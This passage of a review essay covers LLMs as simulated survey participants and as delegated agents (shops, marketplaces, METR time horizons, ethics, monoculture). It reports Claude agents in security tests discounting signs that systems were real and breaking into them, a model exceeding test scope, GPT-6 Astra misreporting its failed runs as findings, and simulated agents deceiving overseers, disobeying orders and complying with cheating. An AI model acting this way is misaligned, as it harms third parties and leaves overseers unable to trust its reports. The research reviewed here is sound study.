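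The low price is most useful for checking results. A researcher might run the simulation 100 times to test whether a finding holds with new wording and new random draws, which would cost about $300 with Perplexity's model or $44,000 with GPT-6 Sol.

Inexpensive simulated decisions are useful only if they resemble human ones. In November 2026 Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models and eight LLMs with human data from three sources: a survey asking American households what they would do if their income rose or fell by 10%, a set of economic games, and a field experiment in which job applicants chose between two working arrangements at different wages. The four decision models that lead on general benchmarks matched the spread of human answers more closely than the LLMs did in nearly every comparison.

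In the job experiment, the share of people choosing the more flexible job rose gradually as its relative pay improved. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual change, while the LLMs switched abruptly from one job to the other. About 25 to 30% of the human applicants apparently chose at random because they weren't paying attention. The researchers removed the effect of this inattention before making the comparison, and nearly all the models showed almost no inattention. A simulation of how real applicants fill in the form would have to add the random choices back.

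The results from the games are less encouraging. All the LLMs did better than the leading decision models at giving typical human answers, but the measure makes them look better than they are. It compares one answer from the model with one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is more common among people. Suppose 40% of people choose A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C. A model that always says A wins 60% of the time, while a person compared with another person wins only 33% of the time. A model can therefore score higher than people at seeming human, as also happened with the ratings in Smallville.

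The decision models matched the human spread in the games better than the LLMs did, but simply giving every range of answers the same probability, without a model, also beat every LLM. The leading decision models did at most 2.4 percentage points better than this equal guessing, and Jev did worse. The decision models may have beaten the LLMs largely because they spread their answers more widely. Their results on the spending survey are stronger, since all four clearly beat equal guessing and matched the LLMs on typical answers. Both kinds of model were trained after the human data came out, so leakage is possible in all three tests.

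A simulated society also needs people who stay different from one another, and these tests did not measure that. Suppose that 30% of households save in every period. In one society the same households save each time, and in another every household has a 30% chance of saving each time. A survey of any single period would show no difference between the two. After 50 periods, 30% of households in the first society have saved every time and the rest have never saved, while nearly every household in the second has saved between 9 and 21 times. A decision model that gets the 30% right will produce the second society unless something in the prompt, such as a persona or a record of past choices, keeps each household consistent.

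## Agents making decisions at work

Someone who delegates a purchase or a piece of research to an agent wants good decisions and wants to know roughly what the agent will do. Resemblance to people matters here mostly as a guide to which mistakes to expect, whereas a simulated household fails if it makes more sensible decisions than a real one would.

Anthropic gave an AI agent a shop to run and watched how it made decisions, as employers usually do with a new employee.

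### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, did the physical work. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, and it had to avoid going bankrupt.

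Claudius was good at finding suppliers, even for unusual requests, but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Employees also talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that an employee discount makes little sense if nearly all the customers are employees, Claudius agreed and announced that the discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

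Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, was too generous to customers, as many human shopkeepers are to people they like. But it also briefly claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, a mistake with no obvious human counterpart.

A laboratory test would probably have missed the return of the discounts. In a typical choice task, the model has all the facts in its prompt and nobody argues with it, whereas Claudius had to stick to a decision for days while customers kept asking for cheap goods. The main advantage of watching an agent at work is seeing how it responds to that kind of pressure. The disadvantage is that one shop over one month is a single run. Nobody gave a human beginner the same refrigerator, budget and customers, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to the agent and how much to the business. The customers also worked at an AI company, and some were trying to trick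 the agent.

A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better, and weeks with a loss became rare. The company moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools for tracking stock and customers, and opened shops in New York and London. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which the company considers one of the most useful changes.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to restrain Claudius's generosity, but this helped less. The new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the supervisor probably shared the weakness it was supposed to correct. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers also continued. In one case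 the agents favoured signing a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, until someone told them about a 1958 American law against onion futures.

We can't tell from the second phase which change made the shop profitable, because the model, the tools, the procedures and the locations all changed. To find out, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools at one site and the new model with the old tools at another. Any company that introduces AI along with other changes has the same problem. If a bank uses simulated customers to redesign its letters and more people reply, the new letters may be better even if the simulation contributed nothing. To test this, the bank would need to send some customers letters redesigned without the simulation.

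Later experiments gave agents more to do. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real boutique in San Francisco, with an AI manager, a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. One employee had told their agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". The sum was trivial, but the seller's agent was supposed to get the seller a good price. One exchange doesn't show that sellers lose money this way, but it raises the question of whether agents bargain less hard when copies of one model act for both sides.

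### Choosing from a page of products

Researchers can have proper controls if they build the shop themselves. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a mock online shop for agents that can read images as well as text.

The researchers randomly change each product's position, price, rating and labels. If an agent buys more from one part of the page, the position must be the cause, since the products there are no better on average. The method works even if people don't agree on which product is the right one to buy.

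All the models favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and choose those the shop had endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings made them more likely to choose a product, though how much more likely varied sharply between models. A customer who switches models may therefore get a different product from the same page and request.

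Economists often describe such choices with a formula in which each product j has an attractiveness u_j, and

probability of choosing j = e^(u_j) ÷ (sum of e^(u) over all the products)

A hypothetical shopping page shows eight kettles in two rows of four. Seven are identical, and one in the bottom row is better, which adds 0.5 to its attractiveness score. Being in the top row adds 0.69, which doubles a kettle's odds of being chosen. The agent then buys the best kettle 13% of the time and each of the ordinary kettles in the top row 16% of the time. The best kettle's maker would gain more sales by moving it to the top row than it gained by making it better.

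People also favour options at the top of a list. Raluca Ursu, in *The Power of Rankings* (2018), used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Customers clicked more often on hotels near the top, but position made no difference to which of the clicked hotels they booked. Order seems to matter because looking takes effort, and people stop before they reach the bottom.

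That explanation fits an agent poorly when the whole page is already in its prompt, so the position effect may resemble the human one but have a different cause. It is also easier to correct in an agent. The program can shuffle the products, ask the model again and buy only if the choice stays the same. Researchers use a similar check in laboratory tests of bias.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market in which agents act for businesses as well as customers. The customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, sometimes negotiate, and pay. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know what each customer wants and can calculate the best result the market could produce.

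The strongest models came close to that result when the search tool returned a good set of businesses, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model was also severely biased towards the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people often take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. This makes sense for a person who would otherwise have to spend an evening phoning more builders, but an agent can usually wait for another reply with almost no extra effort. Suppose five offers would save a customer £10, £14, £18, £22 and £26, and they arrive in random order. An agent that accepts the first offer saves £18 on average, one that takes the better of the first two saves £22 on average, and one that waits for all five and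 takes the best saves £26.

All the customers in this market were agents, so there is no human figure to compare with the 10 to 30. The models are also from 2025, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones, but it would still change what sellers do. If most customers' agents take the first offer, a business should spend its money on answering quickly. Sellers can also adapt to a particular model. In the mock shop, an agent working for a seller made small changes to product descriptions and in some cases won a substantially larger share of the sales.

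### When to buy and when to ask

An agent acting for a user also has to decide how far to go without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studies this with five steps toward a purchase: recommending a product, shortlisting it, putting it in the basket, going to checkout and buying it. In one version of the prompt, the user has delegated the purchase, wants it completed and does not want interruptions. In a second version, the agent only gives advice. Comparing the two shows how much the instruction to finish affects what the agent does with the same evidence.

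Suppose the agent buying a kettle finds one that matches everything the user asked for, including the price, but the product page has no information about noise. The user once returned an appliance for being too loud. A person buying for a friend would probably message the friend before ordering it.

The study's remedy is a second, cheaper model that receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. The instruction to complete the purchase is withheld so that it can't bias the model. If the model classifies the evidence as insufficient, the program lets the agent do no more than ask for confirmation. The second model can still misread a product page, but its mistakes are less likely to favour buying, which is the kind of error that costs the user money.

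### How long a task agents can finish

Shopping decisions are short. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well agents cope as tasks get longer. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person with relevant expertise. The usual calculation fits a curve of the form

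probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

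Succeeding half the time is not enough for most delegation. Assuming for simplicity that β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The real slope differs between models, and few tasks are short enough to test the curve well at high success rates. Still, a manager who needs near-certainty should expect to delegate tasks much shorter than the model's horizon.

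The horizons are also less exact than they look, though their rate of growth is better established. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere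 between 12 and 62.

### Work without an answer key

Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems because a program can check the answers. A program cannot check much of the work that people would like to delegate, so METR added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

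Agents are also improving at tasks that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for judgement.

In an earlier evaluation, from June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An agent that makes these errors can carry out every later step correctly and still produce something useless.

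Epoch AI, a research group, tried to automate its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which the leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra gave those models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, though it had many examples to follow.

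Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. Someone also has to find the mistakes before fixing them, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. The researchers had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates it.

The next round came in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a company choosing between them by that index would have missed this difference.

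In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Relying on a first attempt resembles taking the first proposal in a market. Again, the usual human reason does not apply, because an agent can produce a second draft with little effort. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This weakens the common safeguard of having an agent review several drafts and keep the best, because it may choose its own draft over a better one.

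Unlike Project Vend, the Remote Labor Index compares agents with people. Its tasks are real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. When the benchmark came out, the best agent did so on 2.5%.

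| Measure | Who or what decides success | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Mostly automatic checks | Half of tasks that take people 27 hours |
| Epoch's own work | Staff, using the standard for employees | 82% of the standard on average, no task fully met |
| Remote Labor Index | Judges, comparing with a professional's work | 15.8% of projects |

The rows cover different tasks and model versions, so their results can't be converted into one another. But their order is what we would expect if agents do best on tasks where a program can check the answer.

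Figures from inside AI companies suggest the same. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. By Faisal's account, the internal horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the extrapolated ones were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam compared estimates rather than horizons METR had measured, and the companies may time and grade tasks differently. But OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Employees' requests often depend on information that nobody wrote down.

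### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

The most serious errors of judgement on record came from agents that were good at their tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt at concealment.

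In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models: a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion that suits one's aim. The agent could finish its task if the target was simulated but had to stop if it was real. People also reason toward conclusions that suit them. The laboratory test described earlier detected no confirmation bias in Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5, so a model family can do well on a related test and still fail when finishing a task depends on the answer.

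The people in charge had given the models false information, so a human tester with the same instructions might also have carried on for a while. Nobody has run that comparison, so the incidents don't show whether the models were worse than people at noticing.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a mistaken set-up can't explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user's agent would do this.

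A short test can easily miss the problem. If each run had a 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, independently of the others, an evaluator who tried five runs would see no failures 31% of the time.

The four earlier incidents do not give a rate, because we don't know how many transcripts gave the model an opportunity to break into something. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which Claude had had internet access. It later widened the search to about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Most of the 481 million probably gave the model no opportunity to break in, so dividing four by that total would probably understate the rate. The search might also have missed some cases because it relied on Claude to recognise Claude's misconduct.

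### Role-played emergencies

Researchers use written scenarios to study how agents make decisions about war or nuclear accidents, because real trials would be too dangerous. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models in which an agent faced a high-stakes decision. Some agents took catastrophic actions that nobody had asked for, and some deceived the people they reported to or disobeyed direct orders. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous, which is worrying because developers are working to improve models' reasoning.

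The number of runs makes the results look more certain than they are. If the 14,400 runs were divided evenly, each model had 1,200, enough to estimate how often it takes a given action in these scenarios to within about three percentage points. As with synthetic polls, more runs reduce only random error and can't show whether the model would act the same way outside these scenarios.

The scenarios could mislead in several ways. A model trained on many thrillers may continue the story as thrillers usually do. The researchers decide which actions are available and how much pressure the agent is under. A real commander would have colleagues to consult and time to check a report. No people did the same role-play, so it is unclear how many would have chosen the catastrophic action knowing it was a game.

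The security incidents greatly weaken the defence that the models may have recognised the scenario as fiction. In those incidents, the models treated real systems as simulated ones and did real damage. An agent that behaves well only when it believes a situation is real is safe only if it can reliably tell when a situation is real. Researchers could test this by running one scenario with stronger and weaker signs that it is real, and recording what the agent concludes about its surroundings and what it then does.

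## Ethical concerns and the evidence behind them

Simulated people, like written descriptions of emergencies, let researchers study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. Aher and colleagues suggested using them to test what to say to someone who is suicidal, an experiment that would be unethical with real participants. Critics also raise ethical objections, some of which would apply even if the simulations were accurate.

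### Speaking for people without asking them

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with generative AI, including three commercial products. The reasons given for doing so included speed (14 proposals), lower costs (8), more diverse data (8) and protecting participants from harm (6).

Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with LLMs takes power away from them. A human participant can withhold data, withdraw, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper. An LLM simulating that participant won't do any of these things, which gives the researchers more control. Some of the proposals recommend simulating racial minorities and other groups that scientists have historically excluded or exploited. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because even a perfect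 simulation of disabled users would leave disabled people without a say in the product.

The review shows what supporters of simulation hope for, but not how many people have lost influence over research because of it. Many human studies already give participants little influence. Someone who earns a dollar by choosing between gambles on a website has no say in the research, and Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that participation is often shallow. Their objection is strongest when the results will decide something for the people simulated, such as the design of a benefits form, and weak when a psychologist only wants to know whether some instructions are clear. They add that communities may be happy to give up their role, but should be asked first.

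The best argument for replacing human participants with LLMs is that simulation can spare people risky or tedious studies. Agnew and colleagues list several practical problems with LLM participants, including invented facts, opinions that stay fixed after training, and the lack of reaction times or facial expressions. They concede that none of these problems refutes the argument for protecting people.

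Replacing human participants with simulated ones may not prevent harm, because a wrong simulation can move the harm to someone else. If a simulated suicidal person responds well to a message that would hurt a real one, people who later receive that message will suffer. Checking the simulation would require the human study it was meant to avoid. The case for using simulations to protect people is stronger when researchers can judge the result without knowing how a person would react. For example, developers pay people to try to provoke chatbots into writing harmful text, which is unpleasant work. An LLM can take over some of this work, because harmful text is a fault in the chatbot whether or not a person would have written the same prompt.

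### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Simulations can also misrepresent the people they simulate. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four LLMs from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers collected 100 answers for each group from each source.

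Researchers suspected that language models would sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members, because web text rarely states who wrote it, and a text that mentions blindness may well come from a sighted author. For a question about life in America, they made 24 comparisons per group, applying six measures of similarity to each of four models. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a visually impaired person, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

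The six measures all use the same answers, so the 24 tests are not independent. The effect also depended on the question. On political topics, the models were closer to the outsiders in only 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, but in 32 for non-binary people. When the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, the effect disappeared, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

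The evidence for flattening is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. The models often described non-binary people as struggling to have their pronouns respected, while one real participant explained that they use both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's word choices more random made its answers incoherent before they were as varied as people's.

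Training a model to predict text rewards it for keeping minority views. This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' argument that flattening will persist because training rewards models for producing likely text. For example, suppose 60% of a group's texts express one view and 40% another. A model that predicts exactly this split has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.67, while a model that gives the majority view a 95% probability scores 1.23, which is worse. None of the four models was a base model, so the training they received after text prediction is a likelier cause of flattening, and different training might reduce it.

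Newer models have a related fault. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models demographic facts about real survey respondents. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of that in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening because it makes groups look more different from one another, although flattening within groups contributes to it.

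Suppose the real answers have a variance of 1 between political groups and 9 within them, so politics explains 10% of the total variance. If a model halves the standard deviation within each group, the variance within groups falls to 2.25 and politics explains 31% (1 ÷ 3.25). If the model also doubles the distances between the groups' averages, the variance between groups rises to 4 and politics explains 64% (4 ÷ 6.25).

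These errors could mislead anyone who uses simulated people to decide which group to serve. When Chen and colleagues asked which group held a view most strongly, the models picked the wrong one in 50 to 72% of cases. Their results apply only to prompts limited to demographic facts, and Park and colleagues reduced similar distortions by using interviews.

Wang and colleagues accept simulation as a supplement to human participants, for example in pilot studies. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) also concludes that LLMs can complement participants but not replace them. A design team with no blind members could use simulated blind users to list possible problems, then ask blind people which problems are real. Prompts for such brainstorming may not need to mention identity. In Wang and colleagues' tests, prompts with random personal details, such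 as a cat's name and a favourite meal, generally produced at least as wide a range of ideas as prompts that specified race or gender.

### Consent to a digital twin

People may not know that a digital twin of them exists. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented patient, Diego, whose clinic builds a twin from his therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. His therapist tries out messages on the twin before using them with him. If Diego says that involving his family would do harm and the twin predicts that it would help, the clinic has to decide whether to rely on his judgment or the prediction. An insurer might later want to use the twin to predict whether he will keep up his treatment.

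Diego may have agreed to let the clinic use his records without realising that it would simulate his reactions. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want separate permissions for collecting data, building the model, running simulations, acting on the results and sharing the twin with others. They also want people to be able to pause or retire their twins.

Existing rules only partly cover these concerns. European data protection law gives people rights to see and correct their data, but a simulated reaction is harder to correct than a wrong address. The law's safeguards for fully automated decisions may not apply if a therapist consults the twin and then decides. Research ethics rules may not apply either, because the clinic is treating Diego rather than studying him.

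These cases are hypothetical, and the twins that Peng and colleagues tested on new questions were hardly more accurate than demographic simulations. A therapist who relied on an inaccurate twin could still misjudge Diego, and someone could use an accurate one to manipulate him.

A digital twin can answer any question, including those that the person it simulates would have refused to answer. This makes it more than an extension of the predictions companies already make about their customers without asking permission for each one, since an ordinary sales forecast answers only one question. *Habermolt* (2026) also points out that the people being simulated usually have no way to see or correct the systems that stand in for them.

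Withdrawing consent can also be difficult in practice. Peng and colleagues report about 15,000 downloads of Twin-2K-500, the public dataset behind their twins. Anyone with the file can build the twins. If a participant withdrew consent, the researchers could delete the original answers but not the downloaded copies. Park and colleagues avoided this by keeping their interview transcripts private.

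### Trusting an agent, and answering for it

People who delegate to an agent may trust it too much because it sounds human. Someone who explains a contract clearly usually understands it, but an LLM can write just as clearly when it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra, for example, presented its own failed test runs to Epoch AI as a key finding.

Several results described earlier suggest that this concern is reasonable, but none isolates the effect of sounding human. The medical chatbots failed to help the public identify conditions, but this was partly because users left out important details. In the coordination games, the version of GPT-4 that seemed more human was also the better partner. Sounding almost human might even reduce trust. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) notes that agents that seem almost human, but not convincingly so, can make people uneasy.

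In a direct test, researchers would give people the same advice, some of it wrong, in a human-sounding voice and in a plain one. They would count how often people accept the wrong advice and how often they reject the right advice, because too little trust in a reliable agent is also a problem.

When an agent makes a mistake, it can be unclear who should answer for it. In another of Bonagiri and colleagues' invented cases, a designer called Maya has a twin that writes messages in her style and commits her to a deadline she would have questioned. Her colleagues assume she agreed to it. If she misses the deadline, the company that sold her the twin can blame the data she gave it, and she can blame the company. Bonagiri and colleagues call such cases "moral crumple zones", meaning that a person takes the blame for an automated system they did not really control.

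An incident can also have more than one cause. Anthropic blamed the Claude security incidents on both its own operations and its models. If one company had made the model and another had set up the test, each could have blamed the other.

The usual reply is that organisations have long dealt with shared responsibility, and that employers already answer for many of their employees' mistakes. This reply is good when one company clearly controls the agent, but weaker when an ordinary user combines one firm's model with another firm's program and a shop run by a third. Detailed records would show what each of them did, but someone would still have to decide who pays.

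### Cheating through an agent

Delegation can also make it easier to do wrong without feeling responsible. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

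| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. A person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, without explicitly telling it to report a 1 as a 6. The dial may exaggerate the effect, because it had five settings between the two ends and an undecided person might well have chosen one of them. But the main results also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people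 into honest and dishonest.

People give LLM agents instructions in ordinary language, so the researchers next had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and an LLM. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40% of such requests across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, even though refusing cost them money.

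Participants described about 15 in every 100 of their instructions as requests for full cheating. By a rough estimate, LLMs that comply about 95% of the time would carry out 14 of these, while human agents would carry out four to six. Full cheating would therefore more than double even if people requested it no more often.

The findings give less support to the claim that AI makes people ask for worse behaviour. In the tax task, people wanted LLM agents to declare 82.9% of their income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted human agents to declare. The large effects came from the training data and the dial, designs that developers can avoid. Köbis and colleagues also note that machines may leave more evidence of wrongdoing than human helpers do.

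Newer models have replaced all four LLMs and may refuse more often. In the experiments, the most effective safeguard was a sentence explicitly banning misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. This is hard to apply widely because each task needs its own ban.

Even if an agent were reliably honest, people would still have to choose it. In a supplementary experiment, participants who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which moral agents increase cooperation at first but make cooperative preferences rarer, which eventually reduces demand for the agents.

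### When many agents make the same mistake

If many agents run on one model, they may all be wrong at once. Suppose 100 deciders each make the wrong choice 5% of the time. The table compares deciders whose errors are independent with copies whose errors are identical.

| | Independent deciders | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that nobody is wrong | 0.6% | 95% |
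| Chance that more than 10 are wrong | 1.1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | about 1 in 10^130 | 5% |

If 100 deciders each have a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of one another, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.05^100, which is practically zero. If each agent buys a kettle for a different household, the average loss is the same whether their errors are independent or identical. Identical errors are worse when one good decision can make up for a bad one, as when a rejected applicant tries another employer. They are also worse when simultaneous errors do extra damage, as when every commuter takes the same road.

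Each decision-maker may still have a good reason to use the same tool as everyone else. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each employer yet leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would.

Using different models does less to prevent shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

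Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same LLM, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

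But a shared model also had some benefits for applicants. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so the number of jobs was fixed. When the firms all used the same LLM rather than different ones, the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, because those the model favoured could choose among many offers. Sending more applications also gave less of an advantage, which helps people who can't apply widely. The firms did worse, because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters considered best.

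Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, calculate how many independent forecasters a group of N agents is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. Copies of a small Llama model had a ρ of about 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a million copies would be worth no more than 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.70). When ten copies bet against one another on which of two answers was true, the resulting market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. Between different model families ρ was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

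Two deciders who each err 5% of the time would both be wrong 0.25% of the time if their errors were independent. The same correlations as before raise that figure to 3.6% when ρ is 0.70 and 2.2% when it is 0.40, so mixing models reduces the risk but leaves it far above the independent case.

Post-training seems to be partly responsible. When developers trained one 70-billion-parameter model on examples of preferred answers, its accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. But ρ also rose, from 0.47 to 0.75, which made several agents less useful as a check on one another.

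Begin and colleagues used questions based on popular misconceptions, which may have made shared errors more common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excessive agreement can almost vanish when researchers choose a different baseline. For example, models will often fail together on questions that are hard for everyone. People's errors are not independent either, especially if they had the same training. To judge whether replacing recruiters with LLMs adds risk, researchers would need to measure how often recruiters reject the same good applicants.

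### Should agents decide as people do?

In the cheating experiments, human agents refused most requests to cheat fully, which is a reason to want AI agents that share human norms. But they still carried out at least a quarter of those requests, so there is also reason not to copy human behaviour exactly.

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) argues in favour of human-like AI. People work together partly by imagining what others think and will do next, so they should find it easier to predict and work with an AI system that reasons in a familiar way. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) argues that training AI to match observed human behaviour builds in human biases and could limit scientific discovery to human perspectives.

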